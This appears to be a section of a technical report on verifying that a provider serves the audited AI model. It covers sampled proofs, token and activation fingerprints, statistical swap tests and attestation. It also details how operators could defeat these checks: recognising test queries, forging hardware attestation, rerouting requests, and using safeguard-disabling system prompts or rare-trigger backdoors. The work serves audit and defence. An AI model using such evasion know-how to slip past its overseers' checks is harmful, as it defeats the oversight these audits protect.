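Song's FlashProve-Next (November 2026), an independent project despite its name, is an attempt to avoid both the integer model and the cost of proving everything. It works in this order:

1. The provider publishes the model_id, its commitment to the deployed weights and settings, with a setup proof that the commitment is well formed.
2. The server answers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Small additions to the software record the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step.
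3. After the answer, the provider commits to this record.
4. A hash of the commitment, the request and the answer selects random blocks of the computation and random tokens.
5. The provider proves, without revealing the numbers, that each selected block is correct to within rounding error and that each selected token follows from the committed sampling rule.
6. The user checks the proof against the model_id, the request and the answer.

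Rounding errors do not build up, because each check starts from the inputs the server actually used. Song calculates the allowed error for every operation from a declared limit on how inaccurate the chip's software may be. Across five models, about 3.8 million blocks and rows from honest runs all stayed within the allowed error.

Serving does change somewhat. A default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, exceeded the limits by up to 39 times, and correcting it reduced throughput by 1.2–2.7%. The first recording software reduced throughput by 53–85%. A later version reduced it by 1–13%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text.

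Blocks that take more computation are more likely to be picked, so a provider cannot compute only the small blocks correctly and skip the large ones. FlashProve-Next also samples the reading of the prompt separately from the writing of the answer. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, writing is only about 5% of the work. If the two were sampled together, a provider that wrote the whole answer with a cheaper model would have done only about 5% of the work incorrectly.

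Song's tests exposed a loophole in how bad work was counted. A provider could skip half the layers and record zeros as their inputs, and the checks would pass because any weight times zero is zero. This would save 38% of the computing, but only 0.01% of the work would count as bad. Song now also counts a block as bad if the steps that fed it were bad, up to three steps back. A provider could still erase the early part of a text at one layer and continue consistently from there, but Song considers this too exotic to be worth preventing.

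### Results on small models

| Model | Samples | Graphics card | GPU time for the proof | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 153 | RTX 6000D | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 6 | RTX 6000D | 160 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The proof with 153 samples took 570 seconds including preparation, about 103 times as long as the answer took. It allows an error of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so its guarantee is much weaker than that of the 315-sample proof, which allows 2⁻⁴⁰. The third row uses six samples, far too few for a useful guarantee, so it shows only that the software can handle a larger model.

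Song also reports a check that took 10.1 milliseconds, but this was for a test circuit with 64 rows. The fast checking program cannot yet handle a full answer, so users need a slower one that takes about 11 seconds.

In a test on the 0.6-billion-weight model, the verifier accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks. The attacks included weights compressed to 4 bits, skipped layers, a shortened context and a changed system prompt.

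If proving an answer costs about 100 times as much as producing it, a provider could prove a random 1% of its answers and roughly double its computing bill. These checks would expose widespread cheating but could easily miss a few substituted answers.

### How many samples are enough

FlashProve-Next's standard guarantee applies when at least half of the work in a pool is bad. A random sample then misses the bad work with a chance of at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with a chance of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a dishonest provider may make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, each with a new set of samples. The chance that any attempt succeeds is then at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, which is half of the permitted error of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion). 105 is the smallest number of samples that leaves room for failures elsewhere in the proof.

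There are three pools: reading the prompt, writing the answer, and choosing the tokens. The total is therefore 315 samples. For a threshold s, the number needed in each pool is the smallest k for which (1 − s)ᵏ is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵:

| Bad share covered by the guarantee | Samples per pool | Total | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
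| 20% or more | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

The guarantee does not cover a provider that skips just under half of the work, or substitutes just under half of the tokens, in every answer. Song writes that such a provider would still be accepted, but the sampling is stricter than that, because one bad block in the sample makes the proof fail. With 49% of the work bad, a provider would need about 2¹⁰² attempts to find a sample with no bad blocks, which is infeasible. With 10% bad, about 64,000 attempts would be enough, and a computer could probably make them in seconds, since each needs little more than a new random value and a few hashes.

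An auditor can remove most of this advantage by choosing the random seed, as in the 153-sample version. The auditor records the provider's commitment before revealing the seed. If 10% of the work is bad, a provider with one attempt would escape detection in a 51-sample check less than 0.5% of the time.

Sampling is much weaker against small changes to the text. Suppose an official's version of a model changes one word in a 500-token assessment, from "credible" to "doubtful", and the audited model generates the rest. A check of 105 random tokens would miss the change about 81% of the time, even on the first attempt. Song excludes such small tampering from the system's goals, which focus on providers trying to save money. A proof that covers every token, like Sable's, is better suited to a single important decision.

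### What Lean checked

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. FlashProve's developers used it to prove that the protocol is sound (a false claim passes only with negligible probability), that honest proofs pass, and that the protocol's proofs hide the model's weights. According to Solberg, the developers tested the software that carries out the protocol but did not verify it in Lean. Song adds that their work in Lean does not yet cover secrecy when FlashProve proves several requests in one batch.

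Song's own Lean files contain 696 definitions and theorems. They cover the sample counts in the table above, the argument about repeated attempts, the rule for choosing tokens and parts of the masking. Several links remain outside Lean:

- Nobody has proved in Lean that the software that builds the equations matches the abstract system in the theorems.
- The theorems assume the security of the method that commits to the large tables of numbers.
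- The zero-knowledge argument covers an earlier design. Song has not completed it for the faster one that produced the 450-second result.
- The rounding limits rest on paper proofs and on tests of particular chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would need tests of their own.

Song also has not yet found a way to keep proofs from revealing a model's architecture family, and has not yet proved a full answer from a closed model with 30 billion or more weights.

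### Proof compared with attestation

| | Attestation | Proof of the whole computation | Proof of random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the verifier trusts | Chip makers, their keys, and the measured software | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program | The same, plus enough samples |
| What it can hide from the verifier | Weights and prompts | Weights with FlashProve; little with Sable | Weights, system prompt and hidden reasoning |
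| Whether it can hide the request from the operator | Yes | No | No |
| Cost | About 1–30% of throughput on large models | 41–50 times the answer with Sable; 71–93 times prefill with FlashProve | About 100 times the answer for each one proved, plus 1–13% of throughput for recording |
| Largest model tested | About 1 trillion weights | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.6 billion with enough samples for the stated guarantees |

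With a mathematical proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip maker or worry about attacks on memory or on the machine's signing keys. The proof works with any brand of chip the provider uses, and a court could check it years later. The verifier still has to trust the checking program, but can run it on its own computer and have experts inspect it.

Only attestation can protect the user's request from the operator. A ministry that sends case files to a provider would need secure hardware to keep them confidential, even if every answer came with a proof.

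The two approaches also depend on different cryptography. Attestation relies on signatures, including some of the kinds that came under suspicion in December. FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next rely on hash functions, and zkLLM relies on elliptic curves.

Attestation is the realistic choice for covering all of a large service's traffic because it takes much less computation than proofs. Proofs are practical for a small share of the traffic, such as decisions that someone has appealed, if the operator committed to a record of each answer at the time. The operator must also store those records. For the 0.6-billion-weight model, Song's first recording software produced 0.82 MB per token, or about 0.8 GB for a 1,000-token exchange.

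## Can a swap be detected from the answers?

Attestation and proofs depend on the operator installing special hardware or software in advance. Statistical tests on the answers require less from the operator, and some need no cooperation, but their strength depends on what the verifier has access to. An auditor with the weights, the logged requests and the random seeds can check an answer token by token. A researcher who has an open model's weights but sees only a service's answers can compare those answers with ones from a trusted copy. A customer of a closed model has only the public interface.

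### Running the request again

In re-execution, the verifier runs a logged request on a trusted copy of the audited version and compares the results. Requiring identical text doesn't work on ordinary systems, because rounding differences often make two runs of the same model diverge. The rounding varies with the type of chip, the software, and how many other users' requests the server is processing. In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' requests can even change which parts of the network handle a token. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

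In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeat runs of a fixed model on the same input matched the original token for token. Agreement is much worse between companies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 requests to commercial services running two open models, always choosing the most likely token. None of the answers exactly matched the output of their own copy.

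Engineers can remove these differences on a fixed set-up. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and Zhang built a serving program that produced bit-for-bit identical logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, under every variation they tested. In *CoRun* (2026), each of three models gave the same tokens for 32 prompts whether the prompts ran alone or together, though the answers were at most eight tokens long. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a program that generates tokens quickly, checks them, and goes back when it finds a mismatch. If outputs repeat exactly, a verifier can settle a dispute by testing whether two outputs are equal, as in *EigenAI* (2026). The verifier then has to copy the operator's set-up closely, and an operator that uses several types of chip has several set-ups. If outputs don't repeat exactly, the verifier needs a test that tolerates small differences.

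### Token-DiFR

The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR takes advantage of the way serving software commonly chooses tokens. The software adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature (which sets how random the choice is), and gᵢ is random noise generated from a seed. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with the probability the model gives it.

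A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same noise. The verifier feeds the request and the operator's whole answer through the trusted copy in one pass, which often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the answer did. At each position, the verifier finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked and computes

gap = z(verifier's token) − z(operator's token)

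Suppose the temperature is 1 and the candidates are these:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| credible | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| doubtful | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| likely | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose the verifier's token is "doubtful". If the operator's answer also has "doubtful", the gap is 0. If it has "credible", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "likely", the gap is 2.0, which is much harder to explain. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

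Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the operator was honest, over 98% of tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The test detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when the model's working memory was stored at 8 bits. With such minor changes, over 95% of tokens often still matched the trusted copy, so most positions gave no evidence.

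Ordinary differences between chips also hide small faults. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs of the 30-billion-parameter model on two types of NVIDIA chip, the average gap no longer reliably showed when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored detection. They haven't tested the method on services where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one.

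The customer or the verifier should choose the seed. An operator that chose it could try one seed after another until the audited model wrote the answer the operator wanted, which would make every gap zero. Without a shared seed, a verifier can measure how unlikely the answer's tokens are on average, but detecting faults such as quantization this way takes about 5 to 10 times as many samples. An operator can also defeat this test by adjusting the cheaper model's temperature until the average looks right.

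At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so anyone with an open model's weights can check a service without a seed. This check is good at catching honest mistakes, but a dishonest operator could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

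Activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to each token, carry much more information than the token itself. In Activation-DiFR, the operator's software takes the thousands of activations at a token, a, and multiplies them by a random matrix P that both sides share. It sends the short result, the fingerprint f = P × a, with the answer. The verifier computes a fingerprint the same way from the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so comparing a few numbers can approximate comparing thousands.

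Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens, because quantization slightly changes the activations even when the tokens match. An earlier method, TOPLOC, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. To detect working memory stored at 8-bit precision with an AUC of 0.999 in an 8-billion-parameter model, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes of fingerprint per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. In the hardest case, where the provider and the verifier used different chips, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

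Fingerprints of activations do not show that the model wrote the text. An operator could write any text, run the audited model over it, and send fingerprints that match perfectly. This would not save the operator money, because it would still have to run the expensive model. But an official who wanted to change the conclusion of an asylum assessment could write the new conclusion first and then compute valid fingerprints for it. Token-DiFR covers this case, because words the model did not choose would usually leave large gaps. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are highest.

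Both need the weights. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with a copy can carry out the check.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

If a service shares no seeds or fingerprints, a verifier with the weights can still ask whether its answers look like the model's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character, and compute

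distance = (average agreement within the copy's answers) + (average agreement within the service's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the verifier can shuffle the two groups together, split them at random and repeat the calculation many times.

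With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected altered models, such as quantized or watermarked ones, with a median probability of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Some of the answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's answers would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services were among those tested and all passed. The paper discloses this and says the researchers shared no results with any provider before publication.

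This test repeats prompts, which an operator may notice, and reacts to trivial differences in the text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test always flagged one service that merely left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

Their own test sends each prompt to the service only once, so the prompts can look like ordinary traffic. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times. The verifier scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its tokens tend to be, then ranks the service's answer among the 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is about 0.37. Over 100 prompts, an honest service's ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a different model's ranks tend to bunch up.

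Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39–64% for 4-bit versions of three models and 86–90% for hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safeguards. For 8-bit versions it was 5–13%, barely better than chance. An average of 64% suggests that detection became more likely than not when roughly a third of the answers came from the altered model, and an average of 90% suggests that about a tenth was enough.

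### Honest services that look dishonest

These tests compare a service with one reference set-up, but honest operators choose different settings. Suppose the verifier runs the trusted copy at temperature 1.0, while the service runs at 0.7 with a system prompt for short answers. The answers will differ even though the weights are the same, and a naive test will wrongly report a swap.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that such settings shift all of a service's answers together, while partial substitution adds individual answers that stand out. Their test works like this:

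1. The verifier sends 200 different prompts and runs each returned answer through the trusted copy. For each answer, the software computes z, which is how much more surprising the tokens are than the model would expect, divided by the standard deviation.
2. The software finds the temperature at which the z scores add up to about zero. This absorbs shifts that affect every answer.
3. It counts the answers whose z is still above 3.
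4. It compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, the verifier simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, with different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeating words. For each, the verifier takes the count that 95% of honest audits stay within, and uses the highest of these counts.

In October 2026 they reported results for 26 ordinary commercial services of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from other models with answers from the claimed one. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed the mixture when the answers were up to 400 tokens long:

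| Claimed model | Model that wrote the swapped answers | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from a third party | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a cheaper model in the same family | 95% | 100% | 100% |

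An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took up to eight minutes on one graphics chip. Running last year's model under this year's name is the hardest swap to catch, and the third row shows that the test can miss it almost entirely. The test is also not meant to catch quantization, because the legitimate set-ups include 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

The results depend heavily on which set-ups are listed as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 26.9% in the test with short answers. They also adapted the tests of Gao and Zhu to the full list, which made both too insensitive to detect any 10% mixtures with 200 requests.

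### With only a public interface

Nobody outside the provider can run a trusted copy of a closed model, so a verifier needs another reference. For example, a verifier can check a reseller by comparing the reseller's answers with answers from the provider's own service.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents IRIS, a test that relies on language models being bad at producing random output. The verifier asks the trusted service and a library of other models for random digits or coin flips, and trains a classifier on 179 features of the replies, such as how often each digit appears. The verifier uses a small trial to predict how many requests the audit will need, then sends the same kind of request to the suspect service and counts the replies that are untypical of the claimed model.

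In simulated mixtures of 17 commercial models, a test using 80 requests detected 85% of services that swapped 30% of their answers, on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers only the 218 of 272 pairs of models that the test could tell apart well. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models. By a more lenient measure, which is how well the test's scores rank swapped services above honest ones, about 64 requests were enough when 5% of answers were swapped. When the substitute model is in the library, the test can also estimate the share of swapped answers to within about four percentage points.

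IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to real differences in quantization and software. A flag therefore doesn't prove that someone swapped the model. If a provider replaced its closed model everywhere, the reference would change too, unless an auditor had recorded the audited version's replies and could prevent the provider from altering that record.

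Other tests look for different habits. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a service and a reference choose each available tool when they get the same tasks. But according to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a reseller could hide a swap from tests of habits by keeping the claimed model's text in the conversation history and switching models later.

A stronger test is possible if the provider cooperates once, before deployment. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) presents SUMMARK, which uses the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside their answers. For each model, the auditor secretly selects 30% of the vocabulary and trains an adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often, but only in its summaries. The provider runs the adapter without seeing the list. To check an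 answer later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in its summary and compares the total with what the claimed model normally produces.

The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the main tests, they swapped half of the answers, and the auditor judged each summary separately. At a 1% false-alarm rate, SUMMARK caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of the swaps, depending on the subject, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average on mathematics from over 99% to 79%. In the worst case, a cheaper model trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the claimed model 62.9% of the time.

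Even a perfect result covers only the summary. A provider could have the audited model write the summary and a different model write the answer.

### How many answers to check

Suppose an operator swaps a share p of its answers at random, and the verifier checks n answers with a method that never makes a mistake. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one swap is

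1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are swapped, the probability that 300 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, reaching that probability takes 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of answers swapped. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million answers as for ten thousand.

Real checks can miss swaps or flag honest answers, and these errors have very different consequences. If a check misses half of the swaps but never flags an honest answer, the verifier needs twice as many checks. If it catches every swap but also flags 1% of honest answers, as SUMMARK's threshold allows, then 300 honest answers produce about three flags, so a single flag doesn't prove a swap. The verifier has to show that there are more flags than an honest service would produce. If 1% of answers are swapped, the expected rate of flags rises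 only from 1% to about 2%.

The table gives the approximate number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection, with a false-alarm rate for the whole audit of at most 5%:

| Share of answers swapped | Perfect check | Check that misses half of the swaps | Check that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 56 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,650 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 115,000 |

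Zhang and colleagues proved a general rule for IRIS that explains these numbers. Halving the swapped share doubles the number of requests needed if honest answers almost never trigger a flag, and roughly quadruples it if false flags are common compared with swaps.

These figures assume that swaps are random. An official might swap the model only for cases that involve political opponents, perhaps 50 in a million. Even if every check were perfect, a verifier would need to check about 60,000 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of catching one of these swaps. A verifier who suspects a particular kind of case can search far more efficiently by sampling heavily from that group.

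### When the operator recognises the test

The formula also holds only if the operator treats the checked answers like any others. Cai and colleagues see reliance on this condition as a central weakness of tests that send questions to the model. An operator that recognises a well-known benchmark, or a question such as "What model are you?", can answer it with the right model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. Requests for random digits are presumably easy to recognise too. Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to spot, but Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against an operator who knows how it works.

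Mixing in answers from a substitute model weakens the tests even if the operator can't recognise test queries. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of a service's answers came from an 8-bit version of the model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to tell original models from quantized ones by their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Log-probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model, give a much stronger signal, but an operator can stop providing them.

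Re-execution avoids the problem of the operator recognizing tests if the verifier picks requests from the log to rerun after they have been answered. As with a proof of random samples, the operator has to commit to its record of requests, answers and seeds before the verifier picks. The record also has to be complete and match what users received, which users can help check by keeping their own copies.

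### What a passed test tells an outsider

The more often a test would catch a swap, the more a pass should reassure someone. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a service claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B secretly uses the previous release for a tenth of its answers. API-TAIL detected that swap 69% of the time in the long-answer test and 33% in the short-answer test. If false alarms are negligible, passing the long-answer test reduces the outsider's estimate to about 3% (0.1 × 0.31 divided by 0.1 × 0.31 + 0.9), while passing the short-answer test reduces it only to about 7%. If the swapped answers resembled those from the developer's platform, passing the long-answer test would leave the estimate at 10%.

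If a service passes the test, an outsider can reasonably conclude that it did not use a very different model for a large share of the test requests. A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase would almost certainly go unnoticed, and an 8-bit copy or a lightly retrained model might too. The test also does not cover later requests or those from other customers, whom the operator may treat differently.

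A pass also means little unless the trusted copy is the audited version, so the verifier should confirm the copy's hash with the auditor before starting.

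## How could an unaudited model run in spite of these checks?

An operator can pass tests on a model's answers by recognising the test questions and using the audited model only for those. Hash checks, attestation and proofs each depend on assumptions about the hardware, the parts of the system they cover, the machine that does the work and the people who run the check. If any of these assumptions is false, an unaudited model can run despite the check.

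### Tampering with the hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the chip alone can use its signing key. *πCreds* (2026) notes that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current Intel and AMD protections and produce attestations that verifiers accept, including for NVIDIA's GPUs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports a September 2026 attack that could let an attacker's virtual machine pass as a trusted one on an up-to-date Intel system. After such tampering, a server could run any model and still send a report with the approved hash.

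Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about one of these attacks, Intel stands by its earlier statement that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. However, AMD made an exception in December 2025, when it released firmware fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence.

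The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Cloud companies do sell TEEs as protection from the cloud company itself, which has physical access to the machines. A reader of his blog answered that a processor can hardly protect a whole server against every physical attack, and that this would take tamper-resistant casing like that of the devices that guard cryptographic keys. Both points seem right. It is reasonable engineering for the makers to limit what they promise about physical attacks, but a customer told only that the hardware keeps out the operator will expect more than that.

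A quick fix is unlikely. Cloud servers have to protect terabytes of memory, and the makers chose a form of encryption that is fast enough for this but gives weaker guarantees. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham carried out a separate physical attack. KU Leuven reports that the weakness behind it is hard to fix because it lies in the hardware's architecture rather than in software.

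Some attacks need no physical access to the machine. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft found three vulnerabilities in TDX that allowed an attacker either to forge attestation data or to take over the firmware that enforces TDX's protections. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update, but verifiers then have to reject machines that haven't installed it.

### When the operator owns the building

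TEEs protect best when the person who might cheat rents the server and someone else guards it. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services inside TEEs, explains in *Mind the Gap* that everyone who uses a TEE in the cloud trusts the data centre's owner not to attack its own machines. A company that rents from Google can sue under its contract if Google attacks the machines. Rezabek and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, add that a cloud provider caught tampering would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

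This reasoning fails for a government with its own data centre. It has no cloud customers to lose, and an official who wants to run a different model may be able to send a technician into the server room. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance among the ways to get access, and says its researchers' attack leaves no trace.

An outside body, such as a court or parliamentary committee, can make access harder by controlling the server room. It could hold one of two keys, seal the server cases and keep the camera recordings. If the server itself shows no trace, a broken seal or a recording may be the only evidence that someone opened it. How well this works depends on how independent the guards are.

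A chip maker can revoke a stolen signing key only after someone discovers the theft. A regulator that collects reports from many sites could look for reports from the same chip arriving from two places at once, which would be one warning sign.

Verifiers can also check where a machine is, or at least who owns it:

| Check | What the verifier compares | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's public host registry | The machine's identifier in Intel's certificate, and Google's list of its own machines | Covers only Google |
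| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The machine's identifier in its report, and a statement signed by the data centre's owner | Flashbots knew of no deployment date |
| Second security chip, proposed by Rezabek and colleagues | Start-up measurements from the processor, and those from a chip that the cloud provider has certified | Prototype only, on Intel processors |
| Signal timing | The claimed location, and the distance a signal could have covered | Cannot tell neighbouring buildings apart |

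Only Google's registry appears to be in regular use. Flashbots has built it into its verification software, so Flashbots' users can tell a Google data centre from what the company calls "someone's basement". Intel's scheme would work for any owner. The owner lists the permanent identities of its processors and signs a statement for each machine built from them. When it sells or retires a machine, it resets the machine's identity or revokes the statement, so a buyer cannot pose as the old data centre. This works only if the owner keeps its inventory up to date.

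The timing check in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the speed of light to limit how far away a machine can be. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal takes 4 milliseconds to reach a machine and return, the machine is at most 600 km away. Each measurement from a known place therefore gives a circle that must contain the machine, and a claimed location outside any one of these circles is false. An operator can delay a signal but cannot speed it up. Of the 169 probes that responded, one reported an impossibly short time because its own registered location was wrong, and the software discarded it.

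Location checks help when a ministry rents servers from a company its officials do not control. They add little if the ministry owns the data centre, because the ministry would then be the trusted owner, and a timing check would only confirm that the server is in the ministry's building. For the checks to be useful, the government would have to let a third party host the servers or let outsiders guard them.

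### Parts that the check does not cover

Genuine hardware can report accurately on one part of a system while the operator changes another. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many servers, has the hardware sign a digest of the firmware, the operating system and the server program. If the model calls a tool or has its answers filtered on another machine, the operator can change that tool or filter without changing the digest.

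The auditor's manifest should list prompts, adapters, tools and filters, so the verifier can check which hash covers each item. If the coverage of an item is in doubt, engineers can change it on a test server, for example by adjusting a filter threshold or swapping an adapter, and then request a new report. If the report and the records it refers to stay the same, the check doesn't cover that item.

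Tools are harder to cover because their results can change legitimately. A search of court decisions returns different documents as the courts publish more, so no fixed hash would keep matching. An official who controlled the database could leave out every decision that favoured applicants, and the audited model would then give bad advice even though its weights were unchanged. Protected software can instead add a hash of each tool's results to the signed record of the answer. If the ministry also keeps the results, an appeals board can later see what the model read and ask what was missing.

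A router could send some requests to an unaudited model while every report from the attested server remains valid. For example, a ministry's router might send most asylum cases to the attested server but divert those from one country. The caseworker's program can prevent this by encrypting each request to the attested server's key, as Cohere's proxy does, so that a machine without the key can't read the case. The router could still drop requests or sort them by sender, but people would notice if their requests went unanswered. Where encryption isn't possible, the ministry can compare the number of requests its caseworkers sent with the number of signed answers. A gap would reveal the diversion, provided that the caseworkers' system, rather than the router, does the counting.

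### A second machine that does the real work

An operator can keep an attested server running but process users' requests on another machine. It may try to pass that machine off as the attested one by forwarding the genuine server's reports. The usual defence is to put the server's public key in the report, but this may be weaker than its designers intended. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None prevented a client from checking a genuine server while sending its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on which software is running rather than where, which is another reason to add location evidence. An internet standards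 group is now including formal verification (mathematical checks of a protocol's design) in its work on the problem.

The operator could also run the audited model as declared while officials get their advice from a different model on an undisclosed machine. No check on the audited server can reveal this, so the defences have to cover the whole organisation.

An inspector could account for every chip by comparing purchase records with the machines in the building and the work assigned to each. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, including for models it uses only internally. This approach works well for large operations, such as a second fleet serving millions of users, but a single ministry may need very little hardware. Schnabl and colleagues measured 202 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. At that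 speed, the chip could generate 10,000 assessments of 1,000 tokens in less than 14 hours. The volume of network traffic would not reveal this use either, since the assessments amount to about 40 MB of text, roughly the size of ten photographs. The inspector would have to know the destination of every connection, and would still miss an official who pasted a case into a commercial chatbot on a private phone.

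The ministry's case system could also refuse any AI-written text that arrives without a valid signed statement or proof. The second machine's output would then be useless in the official process, even if nobody found the machine. Protected GPUs already follow a similar rule, releasing their session keys only after attestation succeeds, according to Asad and Grunseid. An official could still retype text from another model as if it were their own, and the audited model may repeat text that somebody put in its prompt. A reviewer can spot the repetition if the prompt is kept with the answer, but nothing in the signed record reveals the retyping. Whoever controls the case system can also switch the requirement off, so a second body, such as an appeals court, should check the statements again.

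Inspections can find machines that appear in no record, particularly if inspectors arrive unannounced and talk to staff. Random sampling alone is weak. If 5 of 500 servers run an unaudited model, inspectors who examine 50 at random have a 41% chance of examining at least one of the five, and those who examine 150 have an 83% chance. Sampling can't select a server that is missing from the inventory, but a technician who maintains that server knows it exists, so interviews can reveal it. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the access they want for auditors.

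For a ministry, I would rank the signed-statement requirement first, since it costs little and works no matter how small the second machine is. Chip accounting suits large providers, which would find it hard to hide an undeclared fleet. Inspections cost the most, but outsiders have few other ways to check a government that controls both the case system and the records.

### An old version comes back

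A version that was once approved keeps its valid signature and its place in the log. If testers later find that it is easy to misuse, an operator who wants such a model could redeploy it, and it would pass a check against a list of every version ever approved.

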